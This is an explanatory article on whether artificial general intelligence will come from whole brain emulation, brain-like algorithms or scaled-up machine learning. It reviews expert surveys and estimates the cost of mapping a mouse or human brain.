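# Will artificial general intelligence come from copying the brain, reverse-engineering it, or neither? Expert views and the arguments about them

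## The possible routes to AGI and how to tell them apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across the range of tasks that capable humans manage, including new science and long projects. Researchers disagree about how people will build it, if they ever do. Some expect engineers to copy a brain into a computer, neuron by neuron. Others expect them to find out how the brain learns and then write software that learns in the same way. Much of the AI industry instead hopes to reach AGI by improving the methods behind today's chatbots. People who agree on every fact about brains and computers can still give different forecasts because they define these routes differently.

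### What counts as AGI

Experts do not agree on a definition of AGI. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists the kinds of definition that a 2023 Google DeepMind paper found in the literature. Some require a machine to pass as human or to be conscious. Some define AGI by analogy to the human brain. Others are based on human-level performance on cognitive tasks, the ability to learn new tasks, economically valuable work, or flexible and general capabilities.

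How people define AGI settles some questions before they look at any evidence. Those who define it by analogy to the brain have already decided that it will be brain-like. Those who require consciousness have to ask whether computer chips can be conscious, which no feat of problem-solving would answer. Under a definition based on cognitive tests, by contrast, a system could qualify as AGI while still being unable to run a year-long project.

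The last difference matters most for current systems. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, began publishing an online series on brain-like AGI in 2022 and announced a revised edition in January 2026. In that announcement, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that today's chatbots are not AGI, and that attention to benchmarks and "book smarts" hides large gaps in their ability to plan and carry out long tasks on their own. A better exam score would not refute him, and someone who defines AGI by exam scores could accept that all of those gaps exist and still say that AGI had arrived. Judging an AI by what it gets done, including long projects, sets roughly the same standard as Byrnes does. This standard doesn't consider consciousness or resemblance to the brain, so it doesn't favor or exclude any route by definition.

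### Brains and artificial networks

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other cells. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's activity makes the next neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and most neuroscientists think that brains store much of what they learn this way. In mammals, much of perception and planning depends on the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, as does much of language in humans.

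The number of neurons and synapses in a brain varies enormously between species. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole brain of a fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Such a map is called a connectome. The roundworm *C. elegans*, the first animal to have its connectome mapped, has only about 300 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) equates a million neurons with roughly 1% of a mouse brain, which implies a total near 100 million, though direct counts are usually around 70 million. One cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex holds about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and 523 million synapses. The usual estimate for a human brain is 86 billion neurons, some 16 billion of them in the cortex. It probably has a hundred trillion synapses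 or more, though nobody has counted them directly.

An artificial neural network is based on a much simplified version of this idea and uses the same vocabulary. Its "neurons" are units of arithmetic. Each one multiplies the outputs of other units by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total. To train the network, a program shows it examples, measures how wrong its answers are, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this a very large number of times.

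A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, attributes the breakthroughs of the past decade to starting with a generic network and increasing its size and training data, a strategy researchers call scaling.

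In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions, a reward function scores the outcomes, and the learner adjusts to score higher. If the learner also builds a model of the world and plans with it, the method is called model-based reinforcement learning. AI companies now routinely apply reinforcement learning to LLMs after training them to predict text.

### Three routes and a remainder

A whole brain emulation is a program that reproduces a particular brain's components and causal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. Zanichelli and colleagues use a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A *simulation* gives the same outputs as the original by any means, while an *emulation* gives them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of biophysical detail. In an example from Zanichelli and colleagues, an LLM trained on a person's diary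 may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but the diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the LLM will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Because the literature uses "whole" loosely, they set the threshold at 90% of the brain's neurons.

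Brain-like AGI is software that uses the main algorithmic principles behind human intelligence without copying any individual, so it would not have any particular person's memories. Eth (2017) notes in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that emulating a brain takes more knowledge of its details than borrowing from it does, but less conceptual understanding. Someone could in principle emulate a brain with little idea why it works.

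The mainstream machine learning route to AGI uses the same family of methods as today's leading systems. Developers train large neural networks on very large amounts of data, then refine them through reinforcement learning. They don't need a theory of the brain to do this.

AGI might also come from other routes, such as rules of logic that programmers write by hand, an evolutionary search through possible programs, or a principle nobody has thought of yet. It might also come from a mixture of routes. Eth places the simulation of a generic human brain, instead of a specific person's, between emulation and looser borrowing from the brain.

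Other authors divide the routes differently, which makes their forecasts harder to compare. Eth also has three categories, but his "de novo AGI" (AGI built from the ground up) groups LLMs with every other approach that does not start from the brain. He calls AGI based loosely on the brain's principles "neuromorphic AGI". Engineers more often use "neuromorphic" for chips whose circuits imitate neurons and their spikes, and such chips could run any kind of software, brain-like or not.

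### Marr's levels

In his 1982 book, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for studying any information-processing system, and these levels make the routes easier to tell apart. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level is the physical form that carries out those procedures.

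Ku and colleagues retell one of Marr's examples, a cash register. At the computational level, it does arithmetic, which is why the order of the items doesn't affect the total. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits and carry the tens, or it might work in binary. At the implementation level, it might consist of cogs or transistors. Either procedure can run on either kind of hardware and produce the same total.

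Whole brain emulation copies the brain at the implementation level, which also reproduces its algorithms, whether or not anyone understands them. Brain-like AGI copies the algorithms without the cells. Mainstream machine learning need not match the brain at either level, and it may not fully match at the computational level, because evolution did not shape brains to continue internet text. Ku and colleagues report a sign of that difference in GPT-4, an LLM from 2023. It counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Newer models may well no longer make this error, but it shows how a training objective can affect behaviour that has no obvious connection to it.

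An emulation copies the implementation level only in a qualified sense, because it would run on chips and contain no cells. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI consciousness, divides Marr's lowest level into three: the system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions of the living organism, and the organism's coupling to its environment. An emulation in the sense of Zanichelli and colleagues has to reproduce the causal structure, down to the chosen level of detail. Much of the argument about embodiment is over a separate question, whether the emulation would also need a body and surroundings.

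The scheme also means that an AI's behaviour isn't enough to show that it works like a brain. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reviews a case where inferring algorithms from behaviour went wrong. Cognitive scientists had taken various human abilities as evidence that the mind runs on symbols and rules. Neural networks now behave in similar ways, which undermines many of those arguments about the mind's algorithms, even if rules and symbols remain a good description of the problem people are solving. An AGI could likewise reason, joke and plan like a person while sharing very little with the cortex at the algorithmic level, so nobody could tell from a conversation whether it was brain-like.

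### The learner and what it learns

Marr's algorithmic level is ambiguous when applied to a system that learns, because it could refer to either the learning algorithm or the trained model. Suppose a programmer wants software that can tell dog breeds apart. She writes a fairly short program, the *learning algorithm*, which sets up a neural network, shows it a million labelled photographs and adjusts the weights after each batch. This produces the *trained model*, a file of many millions of weights which, run as a network, can tell a whippet from a greyhound. She did not write the trained model and probably cannot explain it. If she gives the same learning algorithm a million chest X-rays, she gets a different trained model with almost no change to the program.

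Marr's levels can be applied separately to the process that trains a network and to the trained network itself. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) adapted the levels to AI research in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) recounts how they applied them to the deep Q-network, a reinforcement-learning system. The problem was to turn observations into actions that earn the most reward, the algorithm was the rule that trains the network, and the implementation included choices such as the network's architecture. But the 2024 paper points out that researchers can now also look inside the trained network for representations and procedures. These are algorithms too, which emerged during training without anyone designing them.

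"The brain's algorithm" could mean the rules by which a brain learns or what an adult brain has learned to do, such as long division or reading a face. Brain-like AGI needs the learning rules, plus whatever innate structure makes them work. A faithful emulation of an adult brain would also contain what that adult had learned. It would already know a language and perhaps a profession, while a newly built brain-like AGI would know almost nothing and need an education. Byrnes also bases much of his argument about how hard reverse-engineering would be on this distinction.

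### Hard cases

The definitions look clean until one applies them to real or likely systems.

The convolutional network was for years the standard tool for recognising images. It passes the same small pattern detector over every patch of a picture and stacks the results in layers, so that later layers respond to larger and more complex shapes. The design was inspired in part by what physiologists found in the visual cortex of cats. An AGI might contain such a network, but that inspiration alone would not make the AGI brain-like. The network uses one principle of early vision, not the main principles behind human intelligence, and its designers did not take its learning method from the cortex. If architecture counts as implementation, as it did for Hamrick and Mohamed, theyborrowed from the brain only at the implementation level, not the algorithmic level.

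A network trained on brain recordings looks closer to the brain than it is. If it only learns to predict the recordings, it is mainstream machine learning on unusual data, like the diary model with a richer diary. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings are often insufficient to determine a model's parameters, so networks with quite different internal workings could fit the same data. The classification starts to change if the network's builders also make it follow a real connectome and check that it reacts as the living brain does when they stimulate or silence particular neurons. The boundary is not sharp, and Zanichelli and colleagues themselves grade models along seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types and the realism of the changes at synapses.

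The case most likely to be hard to classify is an LLM-based system that gains continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge while in use without losing what it learned before. Byrnes puts continual learning at the centre of his picture of brain-like AGI, together with an explicit reward function and model-based reinforcement learning. If a company added continual learning to an LLM and the result was AGI, it could be described as either mainstream machine learning or brain-like.

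A reasonable test is where the system's competence comes from. If nearly all of it still comes from predicting text, and the new mechanism mostly keeps the system up to date, then the mainstream route reached AGI with an added component. If the system gets most of its ability from its own experience, by planning with its own model of the world in pursuit of reward, then it is brain-like AGI that started from an LLM. Many possible systems lie between these two and are best called hybrids. The company would probably sell any of them as the next version of its chatbot. A forecaster who had predicted that LLMs would reach AGI and one who had predicted that it would take brain-like algorithms could then both claim to have been right.

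### Whether reinvention counts

Suppose a team with no interest in neuroscience finds a new learning algorithm by trial and error and builds AGI with it, and neuroscientists discover ten years later that the cortex uses the same algorithm. Byrnes counts this as brain-like AGI. Eth's category would exclude it, because in his account someone studies the human brain and adopts key features of its architecture.

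Byrnes has a sensible reason for his choice. His main concern is how to make such a system safe, and for that purpose what matters is how it works, not what its inventors had been reading. But the choice has a large effect on forecasts. On his definition,

P(brain-like AGI) = P(people reverse-engineer it) + P(people reinvent it),

where each case excludes the other. With made-up numbers, a forecaster who gives 10% to reverse-engineering and 30% to reinvention should say 40% for brain-like AGI. A reader who takes that as 40% for "neuroscience will produce AGI" has the forecaster's view of this route wrong by a factor of four. Byrnes's own probability for brain-like AGI needs the same care, since it covers both. (Neuroscience could also produce AGI by way of emulation, which is not brain-like AGI in this sense, so neither claim contains the other.)

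Reinvention is also hard to verify, because confirming that a team has reinvented the brain's algorithm requires knowing that algorithm, and nobody yet knows it in full. Until someone does, "the main algorithmic principles" is vague enough that a generous judge could find prediction, reward and learning from error in almost any successful AI system and declare it brain-like after the fact. Eth's requirement is easier to check, since a project's records would usually show whether its members had drawn on neuroscience, but it reveals less about what they built. It is safest to ask separately whether AGI will work like a brain and whether studying brains will be what gets us there.

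### Seven opinions about brain-like AGI

In the 2022 version of his series Byrnes collected seven opinions that he kept meeting about whether brain-like AGI will come, and answered each of them. He last revised the list in June 2026. In paraphrase, they are:

- The brain already works on the same general principles as today's popular machine learning, so the contrast between them is a false one.
- Today's machine learning is not on a path to AGI at all, and only something brain-like could get there.
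- Today's machine learning will reach AGI so soon that no other research programme has a chance.
- Brains are so complicated, and neuroscientists understand them so poorly after so much work, that brain-like AGI is at least a century away.
- Neuroscientists are not trying to invent AGI, so nobody should expect them to do it.
- The idea of a brain-like AGI is confused, because intelligence needs a body, and because people achieve what they do as societies and not as single brains.
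- Ordinary silicon chips cannot run brain-like AGI, which will need new hardware that works more like neurons.

Some of the seven views contradict each other. Machine learning cannot be both a dead end and a few years from AGI, and if it already works like a brain, the complexity of brains has not been much of an obstacle.

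## What surveys and individual experts say about the routes

Pollsters have surveyed AI researchers for more than fifty years, mostly about when machines would match people and only in passing about how. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe several early polls. In 1972 the AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists, among other things, what brain studies would contribute to machine intelligence. Later surveys suggest that most AI researchers doubted that scaling alone would be enough, but it is much less clear what they expected to work instead.

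### Which approaches would help most

Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers then at Oxford, asked about routes in more detail than most other surveys did. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they invited 549 people to fill in a short online form, and 170 responded. The survey was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is an easier standard to meet than AGI that can do new science, since most professions involve no research.

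They first asked which research approaches "might contribute the most to the development" of such a machine. Respondents could tick as many of 17 options as they liked. These are the most popular ones, in paraphrase, with two others that matter here:

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| The study of human cognition | 47.9% |
| Programs that combine modules for perception, memory, reasoning and so on | 42.0% |
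| Computational neuroscience, as a source of algorithms | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Better hardware | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows of yet | 32.5% |
| Emulation of a whole brain | 29.0% |
| Logic | 21.3% |
| Nothing will ever help | 17.8% |

Only about four more respondents ticked neuroscience than neural networks. The percentages for the 17 options add up to more than 470, so the average respondent ticked nearly five. Someone who expected large neural networks to succeed with a few ideas from neuroscience would have ticked both, and probably hardware and datasets too. Someone who ticked whole brain emulation may have thought that attempts at it would teach AI researchers something useful, even if no emulation became the first machine to qualify.

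The respondents came from four groups, which gave similar answers except about emulation. Among 72 people who had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford, 46% selected emulation, while none of the 29 who replied from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors did. The remaining respondents were 43 participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and 26 members of the Greek AI association. People from the AGI conferences made up about 33 of the roughly 49 respondents who selected emulation, so the overall figure of 29% depends heavily on how many of them answered. The zero out of 29 is also weak evidence, because even if the 29 had been a random sample of leading researchers, the result would be compatible with up to about 10% of such researchers favouring emulation.

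The respondents included 107 computer scientists, 14 psychologists or cognitive scientists, and only three people from biology, physiology or neuroscience. The 42% for computational neuroscience therefore mostly reflects the opinions of computer scientists about a field outside their own.

Müller and Bostrom put little weight on the question. They placed it first to get people thinking about what such a machine would involve before naming a year, and called the list of options an eclectic mix. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only two ticked "never" when asked in what year the machine would have a 10% chance of existing.

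Some sceptics did not take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who had not replied and got three more responses, too few to show whether non-respondents favoured different routes.

### How close the first system would be to biology

In a smaller poll, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) came closer to asking which route will arrive first. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, they collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%, at a conference their institute held in January 2011. One question was "How similar will the first human-level machine intelligence be to the human brain?" They defined such a machine as one that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity. This is close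 to a demanding definition of AGI.

Thirty-two respondents each circled the most likely of three answers. Eight chose "extremely close to biology", explained on the form as whole brain emulation or uploading. Twelve chose "substantially inspired by biology". The other 12 chose "completely artificial", meaning the machine would be related to a brain as a plane is to a bird.

Thirty-two answers are too few to rank the routes. If people of this kind were evenly divided among the three, a sample this size would split at least this unevenly about 60% of the time. Circling one answer also doesn't show how likely a person thinks the other routes are. If every respondent had given emulation a 30% chance, biological inspiration 30% and a completely artificial system 40%, all 32 would have circled "completely artificial" and none would have circled emulation.

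The form had no option for a mixture of approaches, which may have affected the answers. Sandberg and Bostrom compare their result with a survey of people at a 2009 AGI conference, which listed more methods. Those respondents strongly favoured designs that combine several approaches.

The 2011 audience also had an unusual interest in emulation. Another question was what milestone would make people expect human-level AI within five years, and eight of the 24 answers mentioned emulation or uploading, usually of an animal such as a dog or monkey. The hosts had published a roadmap to whole brain emulation three years earlier. Both the 25% for emulation here and the 46% among attendees of the 2012 AGI conference come from events that Bostrom and his colleagues organised or hosted. Sandberg and Bostrom describe their respondents as self-selected and advise taking the results "with a large grain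 of salt".

### Whether scaling will be enough

None of the people above had seen a large language model (LLM). *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that deals with computers and human language, in May and June 2022. ChatGPT came out a few months later, but LLMs such as GPT-3 already dominated the field. The results cover 327 people who had at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who met that condition.

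In a 2022 survey, Michael and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with a strong claim about scaling. The claim was that, with computation and data "that could come to exist this century", "scaled-up implementations of established existing ..." would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17% agreed, but respondents guessed on average that 47% of their colleagues would. This 30-point overestimate was the largest error on any question in the survey.

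The claim concerns language problems, though, and a single important problem that scaling could not solve would be reason enough to reject it. Someone could do so and still think that large models were most of the way to AGI. Many respondents seem to have held roughly that view, since 57% agreed that recent large-scale modelling was a significant step towards AGI. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 57 + 83 − 100 = 40% of them must have rejected the strong claim about scaling while accepting that scaled-up models were progress towards AGI. (The true figure could differ a little, because each percentage leaves out those who took no side on that question.)

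Other questions hint at what the doubters thought was missing. Half of the respondents expected that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of language structure based on linguistic theory, and 51% expected that it would require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. The examples given for the second question ranged from universal grammar and symbolic systems to building blocks inspired by human cognition, so we can't tell how many of the 51% had anything like the brain in mind.

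A larger share, 61%, thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would be clearly inspired by specific results from the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues, who thought the most-cited systems of 2022 drew little from cognitive science beyond rough notions of neurons, attention and tokens, all of which predate those 50 years. But a system can be widely cited without being AGI, and linguistics and cognitive science mostly study language and behaviour rather than neurons.

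The sample leaned towards universities and the United States. Among respondents, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry, where companies were building the largest models. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main association. Many respondents found the survey through Twitter.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, surveyed 475 people for a report it published in March 2025. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of those who answered said "unlikely" or "very unlikely". According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% thought that neural networks alone were insufficient for AGI, and more than 60% thought that human-level reasoning would require combining neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit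 logical rules.

The support for symbolic AI is evidence about what people would add to today's systems, and hand-written logic is no closer to the brain than an LLM is. Many of the 76% may therefore not favor brain-based routes.

Respondents also chose which parts of the AAAI survey to answer. Only 36% answered the questions for *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025), a chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Of those, 79% thought that the current perception of AI's capabilities did not match reality. The chapter warns about this self-selection, since people annoyed by hype have more reason to fill in a section about it. The questions on AGI probably had a similar problem, though the direction of the bias is harder to guess.

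Respondents could interpret "current AI approaches" differently. One might have taken it to mean only larger LLMs, while another included reinforcement learning and other additions companies were already making. The 76% measures opinion up to early 2025, and AI has changed a great deal since then. The figure doesn't show why people doubted scaling or how well their reasons have held up.

### Whether anyone will understand or copy the brain

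Some polls have asked about the brain instead of AI methods. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers gave a multiple-choice poll to an audience that included many prominent AI researchers. One question was how soon people would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. In the results published by Müller and Bostrom, 44 of the 89 who answered said people already did or would within 50 years, 26 said it would take a hundred years or more, and 19 said never.

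The same audience was much more pessimistic about machines. Only 23 of 123 thought that machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence within 50 years, and 50 said never. The comparison is rough, because fewer people answered the question about the brain and "every other aspect" is a very demanding standard. Still, some of them seem to have expected neuroscience to explain thought but not to have expected a complete artificial mind soon afterwards. Their answers about the brain therefore can't be converted into dates for brain-like AGI.

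Most of those opinions again came from AI researchers. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists instead, and published the results in *PLOS ONE* in 2025. Of 312 respondents, about 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The median respondent gave a probability of around 40% that the structure of a preserved brain could in theory be enough to create a whole brain emulation.

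Of these figures, the 40% is about as close as any to a specialist judgement on the emulation route, but it concerns what is possible in principle from a static structure. Someone could answer 0% and still expect emulation to work by combining a map of the brain with recordings of living neurons, or answer 100% and expect LLM-based AGI decades before anyone can scan a human brain in enough detail.

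### Two individual estimates

Sandberg's 2014 working paper, *Monte Carlo Model of Brain Emulation Development*, estimates when emulation technology will arrive and gives a median date of 2064. In a Monte Carlo model, the modeller gives each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, draws values at random many times, and looks at how the results are spread. Unlike with a survey answer, a person who disagrees can change an assumption and see how far the date moves. But the estimate is only as reliable as those ranges, and the most important one for emulation, how much biological detail a working copy needs, is in dispute.

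In the 2012–13 survey, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing by 2040, 24 years before the date by which Sandberg gave emulation the same chance. Someone who accepted both estimates would probably expect another route to succeed first. They could not be sure, because the median respondent did not reach 90% confidence until 2075, which is later than Sandberg's date for emulation. Both estimates are also more than a decade old.

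Byrnes puts the probability of a *sufficiently* brain-like AGI well above half. He includes cases where researchers reinvent the brain's methods, so his estimate depends less on neuroscience. It also doesn't require brain-like AGI to come first. If a company reached AGI with an LLM in 2030 and someone built a brain-like system in 2045, that would fit both Byrnes's estimate and a forecast that the mainstream route would get there first.

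His estimate is hard to compare with the 2011 poll for a similar reason. Sandberg and Bostrom asked how *similar* the first machine would be to a brain, but their middle answer was "substantially *inspired* by biology". If engineers reinvented the cortex's learning algorithm by accident, the resulting AGI would be similar to a brain without being inspired by one, and respondents who thought this most likely would have had to guess which answer to circle. So the 12 people who chose the middle answer might agree with Byrnes, or they might only have expected engineers to borrow a few ideas from neuroscience.

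### Why the figures do not make a forecast

A forecast about routes needs two numbers from each person. One is the probability that AGI arrives by some date. The other is the probability that a given route gets there first, assuming that AGI arrives at all:

P(route arrives first by the date) = P(AGI by the date) × P(route is first, given AGI by the date).

The second set of probabilities must add up to 100% across all the routes, including hybrids and methods nobody has thought of. The surveys don't provide most of these probabilities. Müller and Bostrom asked for dates, but their question about methods let people choose several. The 2011 poll's question was about the first machine, but the poll recorded only each person's favourite route. The AAAI question covered only one route, and the share of people who think a route unlikely is not the probability that it fails.

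Respondents who answered "unlikely" could hold almost any opinion about the brain. Two researchers could both give current approaches a 20% chance of reaching AGI, and so both tick "unlikely". The first might think that the missing ingredient is the learning algorithm of the cortex, and give brain-like AGI a 70% chance. The second might expect a blend of neural networks and logic, or no AGI at all, and give brain-like AGI 2%. The survey would count both in the 76%, and even a perfectly representative sample would not separate them.

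Another problem is that experts in different parts of the subject rarely answer the same survey questions, and better sampling would help with this. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists about memory and emulation, while Michael and colleagues asked language researchers about scaling. A forecaster who wants to compare emulation with LLMs has to combine answers to different questions, given in different years by people who were mostly judging their own field.

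## Whole brain emulation: the argument for copying without understanding, and how far the work has got

The argument for reaching AGI by copying a brain is short. Sandberg and Bostrom worked it out in detail in their 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. In outline, it goes like this:

1. What people can do depends on the physical structure and activity of their brains, and below some level of detail further differences hardly affect behaviour.
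2. Scientists can measure a human brain at that level.
3. Computers can run a model at that level.
4. Engineers can therefore build a program that does what a capable person does, without a theory of intelligence.

A working emulation of a good scientist's brain would be AGI under almost any definition based on what a system can do. We already know that the brain's design can produce human-level intelligence. Nearly all of the dispute is about the argument's premises.

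### How much detail a copy needs

Few neuroscientists doubt that behaviour depends on the physical brain. Emulation also rests on a more controversial assumption, which Sandberg and Bostrom called "scale separation", that an emulator can ignore what happens below some level of detail. Programmers rely on this assumption when they emulate an old games console by reproducing the chip's logic and ignoring the electrons. But the chip's designers worked hard to make individual electrons irrelevant to its logic, and neurons evolved under no such pressure to make their individual molecules irrelevant.

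The roadmap listed eleven possible levels of detail for an emulation, from whole brain regions down to quantum physics. The computing power needed depends heavily on the level. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a human brain would need about 10^18 calculations per second if simple spiking neurons were detailed enough, and about 10^22 if the model also had to follow electrical currents through the branches of each cell.

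Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still considered the question open. Besides neurons and synapses, a faithful copy might need glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) and neuropeptides (small proteins that neurons release, which can affect cells some distance away). They suggest answering the question by collecting as much data as possible on a worm, fish or fly, building a very detailed model, and then removing details to find out which ones the model needs to behave like the animal.

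AGI may require less accurate emulation than other uses do. People who hope to survive as an emulation want their memories and personality preserved, but an emulated chemist could still do chemistry if she misremembered her childhood.

To count as AGI, an emulation would have to be able to learn. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a "minimal" emulation as one with nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, a variety of cell types, and neurons that at least spike on a realistic timescale. A model could meet that standard with synapses that never change. Like a patient who can't form lasting memories, it could not carry out a long project. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* sets a higher standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation, which includes the growth and pruning of connections and is closer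 to what AGI would require.

### Recording the brain at work

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how each cell responds to its inputs. Researchers also need recordings of the neurons' activity, first to set a model's parameters and then to check whether the model behaves like the animal.

Researchers have three main ways to record single neurons. Electrodes record each spike to within a millisecond, but usually in only a few hundred to a few thousand cells. For calcium imaging, researchers genetically alter neurons so that they glow when active. A microscope can follow about a million of these neurons in a mouse, but at 1 to 30 frames per second it often misses individual spikes. Voltage imaging is fast enough to show single spikes and has recorded tens of thousands of neurons in zebrafish larvae, though only for short periods.

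The table shows the best results that Zanichelli, Schons and their co-authors found for each animal, with rounded numbers.

| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at once, cell by cell | Map of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | about 50% | about ten animals |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 70–80% | whole brain imaged, tracing not finished |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | about 1% | one female brain, one male brain and nerve cord |
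| Mouse | 70 million | 1–2% | one cubic millimetre |
| Human | 86 billion | about a thousand cells at most | about one cubic millimetre |

Even the best of these recordings are poor by the standards of emulation. The zebrafish figure comes from recordings at about one frame per second, usually of immobilised animals. Recordings of the fruit fly are poor for such a small animal because the cells in its visual areas are packed too densely for microscopes to separate. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain.

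Recording has improved about a hundredfold since 2008, counting both the number of neurons and the speed. Schons thinks good whole-brain recordings of small insects may come soon if the trend continues, but that recordings of similar quality for mice may not come until late this century, if ever. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect physical limits to prevent complete recordings of mammalian brains for the foreseeable future.

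If emulation requires knowing what every neuron does, the premise that scientists can measure a human brain in enough detail is currently false. Researchers usually plan to infer the activity from the anatomy instead. They can record the neurons of a small animal, then map the same animal's wiring and look for rules that link wiring to activity. They can also use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to switch cells on or off and see which others react. If the rules also hold in mammals, a detailed enough map could replace the missing recordings.

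This plan changes the original argument a little, because researchers would no longer only be copying. Wherever they can't measure something, they have to understand it well enough to fill it in. The conclusion could still be true, though, because the rules would be a theory of how cells and synapses behave, not a theory of intelligence.

### Mapping the wiring

One big advantage of mapping over recording is that it can be done on a dead brain. Researchers preserve the brain chemically and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. They photograph every slice with an electron microscope, and software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading.

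Proofreading takes the most labour. According to Schons, it takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can easily take 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron. By the time of the 2025 report, researchers had fully proofread only 104 of the about 16,000 neurons in the cubic millimetre of human cortex they had imaged.

Even so, costs have fallen far. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse connectomes still cost more than $1,000 per neuron, because mouse neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes.

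Electron microscope images also leave out most of the chemistry. They show that a synapse exists but little about which receptors it has, and the receptors help determine how strong the connection is and how long its effect lasts. Expansion microscopy may solve this. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells, enlarging the tissue until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and they can label particular proteins at the same time. Since the plan for mammals is to infer activity from anatomy, these labels may matter as much as the wiring.

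### What a map of a human brain might cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds research, estimated that imaging a full mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million, proofreading it would add $7–21 billion, and the work could take 17 years. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons argues that it could now take about five years and $100 million. He bases this on expansion microscopy, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, Google software that traces and proofreads neurons.

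His forecast assumes that the price per neuron will fall to $1.43 ($100 million for 70 million neurons), about 700 times less than the current price he gives for mice. It also assumes many systems working in parallel. Schons says PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. At that rate, a 440-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would take 6.5 million hours, so finishing in five years would require about 150 systems running day and night.

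Suppose that he is right about the mouse, and that the unit cost stays the same for a human brain. One way to scale up is by the number of neurons:

86 billion ÷ 70 million ≈ 1,230, and 1,230 × $100 million ≈ $123 billion.

Another is by volume. Zanichelli and colleagues give 420–460 cubic millimetres for a mouse brain and 1–1.5 million for a human brain, so the human brain is between 2,170 and 3,570 times larger:

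2,170 × $100 million ≈ $217 billion, and 3,570 × $100 million ≈ $357 billion.

The answers differ because human brains have fewer neurons per cubic millimetre, roughly 57,000–86,000 against about 160,000 in mice. Volume is probably the better guide, because microscopes have to image all the tissue, including the long fibres between cells, and a larger neuron has more branches for software to trace. For comparison, Schons puts the cost of the Apollo programme at about $300 billion after inflation.

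Assuming a constant unit cost is crude, because prices would probably fall over such a large project, as they did for reading DNA. But without the 700-fold fall in price, 86 billion neurons at $1,000 each would cost $86 trillion, most of what the world economy produces in a year.

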